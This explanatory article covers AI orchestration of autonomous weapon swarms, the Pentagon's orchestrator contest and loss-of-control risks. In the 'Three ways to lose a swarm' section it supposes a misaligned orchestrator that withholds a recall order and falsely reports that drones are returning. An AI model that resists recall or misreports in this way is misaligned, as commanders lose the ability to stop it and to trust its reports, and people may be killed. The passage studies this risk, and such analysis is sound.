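# AI command of autonomous weapon swarms and the risk of losing control of them

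## What a weapon swarm is and what losing control of it means

A weapon swarm is a group of uncrewed machines, usually small aircraft, that share information and adjust to one another to act as one force. Armed forces want swarms mainly because one person can direct many machines at once, and because a mass of cheap machines can overwhelm defences meant for a few expensive ones. Several militaries are building software that turns a single order into tasks for dozens of machines, and advanced AI may take over more of that work. The worry is that the people responsible for such a force could become unable to direct, correct or stop it.

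### More than a lot of drones

A large group of drones flying together is not necessarily a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a world record at the time. An outside computer commanded each one, and the drones made no decisions of their own, according to *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. If one drone had failed, the others would presumably have flown on and left a gap in the picture.

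A hundred separately piloted drones are not a swarm, however well they are coordinated, because the pilots do the coordinating rather than the machines. The working definition of a swarm in *Swarm Robotics* is a system in which "robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". Piloting drones separately also takes many people. By one estimate that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite, keeping a single Predator (a large American military drone) in the air for a day can take as many as 168.

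The number of machines matters less than the word "swarm" suggests. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted or read would accept a swarm of two, while others want at least forty. The machines can also differ, so one may carry a camera, another a jammer and a third a warhead. They must be able to keep track of one another, by radio or by watching their neighbours, as fish in a school do. Typically, each machine runs its own copy of the program and reacts to what it senses, with no central machine steering the rest.

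That last feature is much of the military attraction, because the enemy can shoot down any one drone and the rest carry on. It also makes the swarm harder to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting a swarm's behavior from the rules its members follow, so a team that has tested one drone thoroughly still knows rather little about how forty will behave together.

The definition of a swarm is unsettled and changing. Researchers have worked on robot swarms since the 1980s, mostly with very simple robots, hoping that complex behaviour would emerge from many small actions. The Technology Innovation Institute (2026), a developer of swarm software, considers that picture partly outdated because a cheap robot can now perceive and compute a great deal. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025) argues that a narrow definition of the field has restricted its applications.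 Military systems often combine central direction with self-organisation. An orchestrator, meaning software that turns a person's order into tasks for many machines, can assign those tasks and leave the machines to settle the details among themselves.

### One mission, from order to attack

In a hypothetical case, a captain has to stop rocket launchers somewhere in a valley from firing before dawn. She has forty drones, some with cameras, some with jammers and ten with warheads. She is the swarm commander, the person who gives the swarm its orders and is responsible for it. She marks the valley on a map, sets a time limit and orders the swarm to find and destroy launchers.

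The orchestrator divides the valley into strips, sends a camera drone along each strip and holds the armed drones behind a ridge. When one camera drone crashes, its neighbours widen their strips to cover the gap. Swarms can divide this work by following a leader machine, or by a kind of vote or auction in which each drone bids for a task.

After an hour, a camera drone passes over a long vehicle under netting. Its software compares the image with a stored profile of a launcher and reports a match with 91 per cent confidence. The remaining step is the engagement decision, the decision to attack this particular target.

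With a human in the loop, the image appears on the captain's screen and the swarm attacks only if she approves. With a human on the loop, the swarm alerts her and begins the attack, and she has perhaps twenty seconds to call it off. She may also have no stop button, or the enemy may be jamming her radio, in which case the drone attacks and she cannot stop it.

In all of these versions, the swarm may choose which of its drones attacks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a person picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the machines pick the attacker by distance and payload. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so choosing which drone attacks does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

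The version with a human on the loop therefore counts as autonomous. The US military's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. If an operator must approve each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, a separate class in the same Pentagon directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* quotes the directive's wording, under which these weapons engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

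But the captain and her colleagues did much of the selecting before take-off. They decided that launchers were lawful targets, someone built the launcher profile, and someone set how confident a match had to be. The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that selection has many stages, which people and machines divide between them. An autonomous weapon takes over the final stage, which he calls individuation. In this stage, it confirms that the object in front of the sensor is the thing to be attacked. A person can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape under the netting is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

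One real example is Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and listens for radar. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives at the radar if the signal matches. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy aborts the attack. People make the legal judgments in advance, and the weapon selects the particular radar to attack.

### An unsettled line

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. As of March 2026, they still had no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Much of the argument was over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify, select and engage" a target by itself, or only "select and engage" it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists this among the most debated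 issues of a week of talks in 2025. The negotiators dropped "identify" that May and put it back in December.

A manufacturer could exploit the extra verb in the definition. If a weapon has to perform all three steps alone, then giving a person a token part in one of them might exclude the weapon from the definition and from any rules that come to depend on it. Sari recommends dropping the extra verb and reading "select" broadly, which would close that gap.

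The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), provisionally settled that a weapon can fall within the definition even if a person set the parameters of its targets. So the captain's launcher profile would not exempt her swarm. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks explained that the group understood "specific group of targets" in its latest wording to mean a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as one particular formation. The term does not cover a class of targets from which the weapon makes its own choice.

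In the valley, the captain selects the targets if she orders an attack on the three launchers at the quarry, but the same drones select them if she orders an attack on any launcher in the valley. The chair also stressed that the wording depends on what a system is *capable* of, so drones able to hunt for any launcher would seem to meet the definition even when she names three. Just Security reads the American definition a little differently, as covering a weapon that is able *and authorised* to select its targets.

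The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states reached consensus on the September text. In November a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The American definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition.

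### What advanced AI adds

Autonomy and AI are different. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that AI can be used just to highlight objects on the screen of a person who operates the weapon directly. Harpy, however, selects its own target by matching signals against a library, which requires no understanding of language and no plan.

Older swarm software consists of rules for spacing, formation, flight paths and sharing tasks. An operator typically calls up behaviours that engineers wrote beforehand, such as searching an area or holding a line. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that plans and acts through tools over many steps, can instead take an order in ordinary language, turn it into a plan, and revise the plan when something goes wrong. It can also direct other programs, such as a route planner, the drones' control software or other AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues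 (2026) single out this ability to act in a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors. Agents directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to, which earlier text-generating models did not.

Suppose the captain types, "Keep the launchers quiet until dawn and stay away from the village." With older software, she would have to turn this into boxes on a map and a list of target types. Now the agent does that for her, so it has to decide whether "quiet" means destroyed or whether jamming the launchers' radios is enough, and how far "away" is. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli noted in 2020 that everyday language is much less precise than the mathematics that governs a swarm, and that translating in either direction introduces errors. People used to do most of that translation before the mission, but an AI orchestrator does it during the mission, and the captain may see only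 the result.

An AI could also give the orders, which would make it an AI commander. The American definition covers this case because, as *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes, the directive defines an operator as a person. If an AI commander picks the targets, no operator has picked them, however many layers of software there are between that AI and the drone.

### Three ways to lose a swarm

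Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The captain could lose control in quite different ways.

Her swarm could malfunction. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012, listed coding errors, poor communications and human error among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Swarms can also have a common fault, a defect shared by every machine that runs the same software. One drone might misidentify a farm lorry and attack it. If the error is in the shared software, all ten armed drones can make the same mistake on the same night.

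Operators can also lose control of a swarm without any part of it failing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method for finding accidents that arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. For example, one rule might send a drone home when its radio link drops, and another might move its neighbours forward to fill the gap. Each rule is sensible, but together they could send the swarm, drone by drone, into the range of an enemy jammer.

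Unauthorised people could also seize the swarm. They might break into the radio link, forge an order or tamper with components at the factory. The drones then work perfectly for the wrong side. (Jamming alone is a different case: it cuts the captain off without handing the swarm to anyone else.)

The remaining way to lose control is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its operators intend. Suppose the developers trained the orchestrator by rewarding it for every simulated night without rocket fire. A ceasefire begins, and the captain recalls the swarm. Because a recalled swarm can't suppress the launchers, a capable enough planner might withhold the order or falsely report that the drones are already returning. This could happen with the code running as written and no intruder in the system. Whether AI systems would behave this way is an empirical question,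 but misalignment needs its own name because the usual remedies don't address it. Encryption blocks forged orders, but every order here is genuine. Ordinary testing helps only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in the field.

Loss of control can also be active or passive, a distinction Barrett and colleagues take from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. In active loss, the AI system's own behaviour undermines control, as when the orchestrator holds back the recall. In passive loss, people stop exercising control, as when the captain, after twenty-nine requests that were fine, approves the thirtieth of the night without looking. A human is still formally in the loop. Passive loss requires no fault in the machine, and it makes every other failure harder to catch.

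People in the field also disagree about what "loss of control" means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If the captain's drones ignored her recall for forty minutes, until their batteries ran out, that would fit the EU's wording well enough. It would hardly fit the stricter definition, because waiting for the batteries to run out is a fairly clear path to regaining control. A stolen swarm would not fit the stricter definition either, because somebody controls it.

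In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On this view, the captain can lose control as soon as jamming stops her from seeing what is happening, even though no AI has gained control. Control also depends on who is meant to have it and at what level, so she may lose control of her drones while her brigade still controls the battle.

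How big the problem looks depends largely on how loss of control is defined. The strictest definition has no historical examples, which makes the danger seem speculative, while the broadest includes every jammed drone and so doesn't separate a nuisance from a massacre. For weapons, it is sensible to count any state in which the responsible people cannot direct, correct or stop the system, however brief, because even forty minutes is long enough to kill people. How long the state lasted and what the system destroyed can then be reported separately.

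### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI-commanded swarm is known to have escaped human control, but this is limited reassurance. Such forces are very new (in 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that no robotic swarm was operational), and a military that lost control of one would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Anyone judging the risk therefore has to use theory to connect several kinds of indirect evidence: programme documents, records of secrecy, experiments with human supervisors and with AI models, investigations of accidents with older systems, incidents outside war in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, and official policy.

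## What programme documents and field trials show about the command of swarms

Programme documents show how armed forces intend to divide command of a swarm between people and software. They are weaker evidence of what the software can do, because most come from offices seeking funding, companies seeking contracts or officials speaking anonymously. Field trials and combat provide some of the missing evidence.

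### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, made much of the early case for military swarms. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), he argued that militaries that work out how to command swarms will have a significant advantage. *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) describes four ways to coordinate a swarm, from the most centralised to the least.

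The most centralised form has a single planner. Each drone reports what it sees, and the planner gives each drone its task. In the captain's valley, this would be a computer in her command vehicle that tracks all forty drones and works out which strip each one searches. Everything passes through that computer, so she can intervene anywhere, down to the task of a single drone. This form requires a heavy flow of data in both directions, and an enemy who captures the planner gains control of the whole swarm. If the link goes down, no drone gets a new task, and each does what its designers programmed for that case, such as circling, flying home or finishing its last job.

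A scenario in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, illustrates this weakness. One side steers many drones from a central point and can't adapt when the situation changes. The other side's swarm keeps a shared picture over short-range connections even though the enemy has jammed its links to headquarters. The scenario is invented, so it doesn't test the argument. *Designing for Doctrine*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, adds that forces that constantly pass data between aircraft can come to rely on it too much.

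In a hierarchy, squad controllers each direct a few drones, and higher controllers direct the squads. If the link to the top fails, each squad can carry on under its last orders, but if a squad loses its own controller, its drones are left without direction unless the designers provided a successor. The captain can intervene at any level. An order to one squad changes how it searches its part of the valley, while an order at the top changes the whole force's objective.

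Scharre's example of a hierarchy comes from researchers who built software players for real-time strategy games. Squad agents handled tactics, operational agents moved several squads at once, and strategy agents determined when to attack. He suggests that people could take the strategic layer of a real swarm, but the design doesn't require a person there, and software filled that layer in the games.

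Drones can also reach a consensus without a controller, by voting or by auction. A drone near the eastern strip with plenty of battery makes a good bid for it, and the others leave the strip to that drone. Scharre thinks this suits swarms whose members have only low-bandwidth radio links to one another. If any drone is lost, the rest can hold another auction, and the swarm can keep coordinating if it loses its link to the captain. If jamming splits the swarm in half, however, each half may reach its own agreement, and both may claim the same task. The captain can change the terms of the auction, for instance by ruling out the village or raising the value of a task. But she has no single planner to correct, and a recall has to reach every drone or pass from one to the next.

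In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock, or to changes that others have made in the surroundings, as termites do when they build. The drones don't negotiate, so there are no negotiations for an enemy to jam. The captain commands mostly before launch, by choosing the rules. Later she may be able to shift the drones' preferences. Scharre imagines simulated "pheromones" that make some places attractive and others repellent. He concedes that an entirely decentralised swarm could be harder to control because it is unpredictable.

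The less a swarm depends on central control, the harder it is for an enemy to stop, and to some extent for its owner too. Scharre compares such a swarm to the paratroopers scattered over Normandy in the D-Day airdrop. The scattering wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but it also left the Germans facing small groups of soldiers everywhere, which they found nearly impossible to counter. He writes that simple guidance can be enough for such a force, for example "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you".

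The comparison slightly weakens his argument. A French farmer wasn't dressed like a paratrooper either, but the paratroopers could recognize a farmer without being given a rule. A drone lacks that background knowledge unless someone has put it into the software.

A decentralised swarm can still take orders from its commander, because the links among the drones are separate from the link to the commander. Drones that coordinate by watching one another can also carry a receiver for a recall order. But the enemy can jam that receiver, so the designers have to decide beforehand whether the drones should continue or return when they receive no signal.

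Scharre's ideal swarm would use bandwidth when it is available and fall back on decentralised decisions when it is not. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the captain with fewer powers once jamming starts, and she may not know which ones she still has.

### The places an advanced AI could take

Each of these forms leaves open who or what gives the swarm its orders. An advanced AI could translate the captain's words, plan the mission, assign the tasks or make the engagement decisions, and her authority would differ in each case.

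Translating orders is the AI's most limited job, because the AI does not decide what the force is for. The Pentagon's own example of an order is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east," according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. (A USV is an unmanned surface vessel, or drone boat.) The person giving that order has already made every important decision and can check the AI's translation on a map before anything moves. The AI can still get the order wrong, since language models sometimes produce output with no basis in what they were given, and a dropped "not" could kill people.

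A planner receives a goal instead of an instruction. The order to keep the launchers quiet until dawn leaves open where to search and how many drones to risk, as well as what "quiet" means. The captain may still have to approve the plan, but she is approving something the AI chose to put in front of her, and she may never see the alternatives it discarded. Her authority has become a veto. (How well people use a veto under pressure is a matter for experiments.)

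If the AI also assigns tasks during the mission, the drones start to depart from the plan the captain approved. When drones crash or launchers move, the AI reassigns the remaining drones. The software is meant to spare the captain from approving forty such changes a minute. But some reassignments matter more than they seem to. An AI that keeps two cameras on one vehicle and brings an armed drone within reach of it has come close to choosing the target, even if a person still fires the weapon.

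Once the AI also makes the engagement decisions, the captain no longer decides anything about individual vehicles. She sets the goal, can try to recall the swarm, and is accountable for the result. An AI commander would set the goal too, leaving the captain to supervise and, if the communications link still worked, order a recall.

One manufacturer has publicly shown an AI filling several of these roles at once. In February 2026 the Californian company Scout AI (2026) released a video of its Fury orchestrator directing a ground vehicle and several drones. According to the company, a commander states the mission's goal, and Fury builds a plan and submits it for approval. Fury then gives each machine its task in ordinary language, monitors progress and adjusts the plan. It reads each vehicle's documentation and writes commands the vehicle accepts, so engineers do not have to program every case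 by hand. When one aircraft in the video identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and "autonomously" put the next steps in order. The mission ended with a battle damage assessment, a check of what an attack has done.

Scout AI says that the demonstration used real hardware with no scripted control. However, the company filmed and released the video itself, the demonstration involved only a handful of machines, and there is no published record of failed runs. The commander approves the plan before the mission begins, but the announcement does not mention a second approval when Fury changes the plan, so it is unclear whether a human authorises those changes. Scout AI describes a human "in the loop for supervision", which sounds closer to a human on the loop.

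### Drones and operators in trials and in combat

Older swarm software has had more testing, including with more than 100 drones at a time. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over a test range in California, and the drones flew in formation and made collective decisions without a leader. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned manufacturer, flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017. The American contractor Raytheon BBN reported that one person directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones at an exercise in 2021. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single soldier could oversee more than 200 drones.

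These figures rest on different kinds of evidence. The flights of 2016 and 2017 showed that many drones can fly as a group. The Chinese figure of 200 is a claim by China's state broadcaster, shown with footage that the army had every reason to choose carefully. The number of drones per operator is an unreliable measure in any case, because a developer can raise it simply by asking less of the operator, who could launch a thousand drones if she had no further part in what they do.

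Swarms used in combat have been much smaller. Ukrainian units using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer have typically attacked with three drones, one to scout and two to carry small bombs, and with at most about eight. By 2025 one unit had done this more than a hundred times, according to an officer who used the system. A person decides whether to attack, and the drones coordinate to determine which strikes first. A mission took three people, compared with nine without the software, but that is still about one person per drone, far from one soldier with 200 drones.

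News reports often make swarm warfare sound more common than it is. Many of the mass drone attacks in the Middle East and in the war between Russia and Ukraine use drones with separate routes or separate pilots, which are not swarms. Yet defence reporter Brandi Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) lists drone swarms among the tactics now in use in both places.

The difference between trials and combat suggests that jamming, mixed equipment and a moving enemy are harder to deal with than holding a formation. Giving a large force orders that it can act on is also harder, and the Pentagon has concentrated on that problem.

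### The orchestrator prize

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a prize contest worth up to $100 million, together with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the aim is software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". The software should work with any make of vehicle and coordinate vehicles "at the fleet level". Companies had until 25 January to apply.

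The contest runs in rounds of increasing difficulty. A company that fails a round is eliminated, and none can join after the first round. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg counts five phases in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. The first covers only software, and live vehicles come later. Subsequent phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination".

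The last phrase could mean the whole course of a mission or of an attack, and the published descriptions do not make clear which. Either way, the contest begins with something like translation and extends to work that involves targets. A defence official also said in the announcement that the software would directly affect the "lethality" of the systems.

Several of Manson's sources close to the project said that putting chatbots into weapons platforms had alarmed even some defence officials. These sources thought it important to use generative AI only for translation and not let it control how the drones behaved. They worried that an AI might turn a spoken order into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

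The contest's own description makes it hard to separate translating orders from planning, though the distinction is reasonable. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", as the Defense Innovation Unit quotes him. Software can translate an order to move five kilometres east, but an order that names an effect, such as a quiet valley, first requires working out how to produce that effect, which is planning. If the software accepts the kind of order Donovan described, either the AI or another program behind it must do that planning.

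Donovan also said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. This is stricter than requiring a button to approve a plan, and outsiders can judge the finished product against it.

### What the companies would do

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is named in at least two of the successful bids, though it did not enter one of its own. The contractor Applied Intuition led one of these bids, and a bid document dated 25 January shows how the team divided the work. Applied Intuition would supply the interface and some digital commands, and Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts. Noda AI, a start-up, would supply the orchestration software that controls the drones. OpenAI's part is called "Mission Control".

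Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting authority. OpenAI's official statement was less specific. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's involvement would be cursory, that two partners had chosen to include its open-source model and that OpenAI would ensure any use was consistent with its usage policies. The detailed limits therefore rest mainly on unnamed people and a bid document, and they describe a system that was planned but not yet built.

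A graphic in the bid document gives OpenAI's software the function of "command-and-control" and places it in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machine. The software may only translate between the two, but this wording suggests that someone expected it to have some control.

One person told Bloomberg that the partners would get only OpenAI's open-source model, not its most advanced ones. A weaker model might be reassuring because it is less able to plan, but a contractor can run an open model on its own computers rather than OpenAI's, and can modify it. OpenAI could not then switch off access, and would have to rely on agreements with its partners to enforce any limit.

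Companies can also change their own limits. OpenAI revised its policy on national security work in 2024 and later announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, which a spokesperson said was specifically for defence against drones. In April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't expect to help develop an AI weapons platform "in the foreseeable future", though he would "never say never". Less than a year later, OpenAI's model was part of a bid for software with an offensive purpose. The company can fairly say that translating orders is not making weapons decisions, but its role had become much more closely connected to the use of weapons.

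SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, also entered. Manson reports that people familiar with the matter expected the two companies to work together on the entire project. She reports no limit like OpenAI's, and neither company responded to her questions. In Applied Intuition's team, separate firms handle translation and control, so one would notice if another took over its job. When one group builds everything, an engineer can change the boundary between the two functions with a software update. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, signed an open letter in 2015 that warned of the dangers of autonomous weapons.

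Google and Anthropic also applied but did not take part. Google was selected but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, submitted its proposal during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon rejected such restrictions and said it may use commercial AI in any way US law allows, regardless of the maker's guidelines, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

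That dispute limits how much we can rely on a supplier's promise. If the customer doesn't accept usage policies as binding, an AI's place in the chain of command depends on what the customer wants and what the law requires.

### Agent Network and Swarm Forge

The orchestrator passes the commander's orders down, but the Pentagon is also introducing AI agents that can influence which orders the commander gives. This project, Agent Network, is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The Pacific, Southern and European commands are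 partners, and the system builds on software from Palantir and Lumbra.

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Under this arrangement, the agents help with planning and people decide whether to engage. The January strategy sounded more ambitious. It called for "unleashing" AI agents on tasks from planning campaigns to targeting, potentially including lethal strikes, according to the Los Angeles Times. The department may have narrowed the project since then, or its later description may cover only the first version.

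Agents that are banned from selecting targets can still influence which targets officers choose. Suppose that Agent Network had shown the captain's brigade three launchers in the valley but had ranked a fourth, near the village, too low to appear. The officers would choose among the three, without seeing the option the agents had left out. The Department of War promises rigorous testing and oversight during development, but its announcement includes no measurements of how often the options are wrong or how often commanders reject them.

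The strategy describes Swarm Forge, another of the seven projects, as a competitive way to discover, test and scale new methods of fighting with and against AI by pairing elite military units with technology companies. This is a plan for experiments, and it is less specific to swarms than the project's name suggests. It establishes no chain of command and is not evidence that any particular swarm exists.

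The public descriptions don't connect the two layers, but they would fit together easily. Agent Network could propose an operation, an officer could accept it, and an orchestrator could turn it into tasks for a few hundred machines. Taken separately, proposing operations and translating orders into tasks would look like modest functions. But the officer would be the only person to judge the proposal before it became tasks, and would have only seconds to do so if the system worked as advertised.

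### A new command and an unfinished contest

In July 2026 the Pentagon created a single office for unmanned systems, which the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* calls the "single joint integrator" for such programmes. Its head oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and approves each programme's move from one stage to the next. The office does not cover the largest unmanned aircraft or the Navy's ship-sized drone vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*.

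On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or the Navy has. A four-star officer is to lead it. The department needs legislation from Congress to create the command and has set a target date of 1 October 2027, Vincent reports. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing for the command.

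Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that fighters and engineers can adapt their machines quickly. He called this the lesson of Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt has mattered more than any one type of drone. Ukraine's experience with Swarmer partly supports him, since the software came from a small company working closely with units at the front. But the arrangement also gives very few people control over buying, testing and using the machines, because those preparing the command are also in charge of the product it would buy. West runs the office that launched the orchestrator contest. Strasiser is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt and also manages unmanned systems programmes for the whole department, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

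In its latest account of the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, on 19 November 2026, the Pentagon described software that should let one operator direct a mixed fleet in several domains, such as air and sea, including vehicles that were not designed to work together. Evaluators have put the contest's entries through live testing. The department has not published the number of vehicles or operators, or the names of the companies that remain. Bloomberg's sources had expected the contest to take six months, but it was still running ten months after its launch. The department plans to release the results when it ends.

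Strasiser said that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". According to ExecutiveGov, the test criteria were whether an entry lightened the operator's workload and whether it could integrate a range of vehicles. Both are worth measuring, but an entry could do well on both while the operator understood less of what the fleet was doing, because software can cut workload by consulting and informing the operator less. To check Donovan's requirement, the evaluators would have to pause the exercise occasionally and ask the operator what the machines were doing and why.

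## Why military programmes are kept secret and what secrecy does to oversight

Test results of that kind would reassure outsiders only if the Pentagon published them, and armed forces have reasons to keep them secret. Several of these reasons are sound, but most justify hiding a weapon from a rival. Hiding it from a legislature or from inspectors with security clearances needs further justification.

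### Rivals can counter what they know about

Some military capabilities rely on secrecy to be effective. If an enemy learns which radio band the captain's drones use to keep track of one another, a cheap jammer on that band could do more harm than a battery of missiles. According to *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), rivals may take steps to blunt such a capability if its owner reveals it, but if the owner says nothing, they remain "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", and the owner gains no political advantage from having it.

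Green and Long think that other scholars have overstated the case for hiding military capabilities. In a long peacetime competition, they argue, a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could duplicate it and doubts that the rival can counter it. It has most reason to hide one that is unique and easy to counter, a point they also make in an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017). Their historical case is Cold War anti-submarine warfare. A navy that can track a rival's missile submarines wants the rival to worry about this, but the more it reveals about its methods, the easier they are to defeat.

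By this reasoning, a military should publicise how many drones it has but say little about how they find one another. The argument is somewhat weaker for software, because engineers can change a radio protocol much faster than a navy can replace a sonar network. A military that can patch its drones in a week loses less when a rival learns how they work.

### Inspections can expose weaknesses

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons and letting each other check, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

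In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can break a deal by arming, and another can watch it. An attempt to arm succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The chance of exposure in that period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), or 0.55 when λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. A state caught cheating loses its share of the savings from the deal, so the deal holds only if this expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of arming. This sets a minimum value for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

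In the model, openness also has a ceiling, called the security requirement. The more inspectors see, the better the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and above the ceiling it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If satellites and spies alone can't supply enough monitoring, a deal is possible only when the floor is no higher than the ceiling. If inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether the other side is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

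British records from the 1930s show how secrecy can limit the inspections a country will accept. The Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Half a century later, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two sides reached a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after American negotiators devised narrower checks. These included a factory sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

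The conflict between secrecy and oversight is worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce at many sites, similar to civilian goods and kept alongside other secrets, a description that fits swarms fairly well.

### Nobody can see autonomy from outside

Two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for a captain's approval before attacking. Satellites made some Cold War agreements possible because they could count missile silos, but they can't show how a drone is programmed. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for the same reason, which also applies to autonomy.

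An inspector would have to examine the swarm's code and watch it run. She would then know how the swarm recognises a launcher, how long it searches and what makes it give up, which is most of what an enemy needs to defeat it. An engineer could also change the setting the day after she left. Much of the software has civilian uses too, because delivery drones also have to navigate and avoid other drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to curb a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones.

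A state can hide how autonomous its weapons are without any effort. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) reviewed loitering munitions, such as Harpy, and reported at least 24 models in 16 countries. Governments and manufacturers were often vague about what the targeting software could do and whether anyone had used its autonomous modes in combat. The paper also warns that "human in the loop" is becoming a phrase for reassuring the public, since it can describe someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

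### Publicity invites resistance

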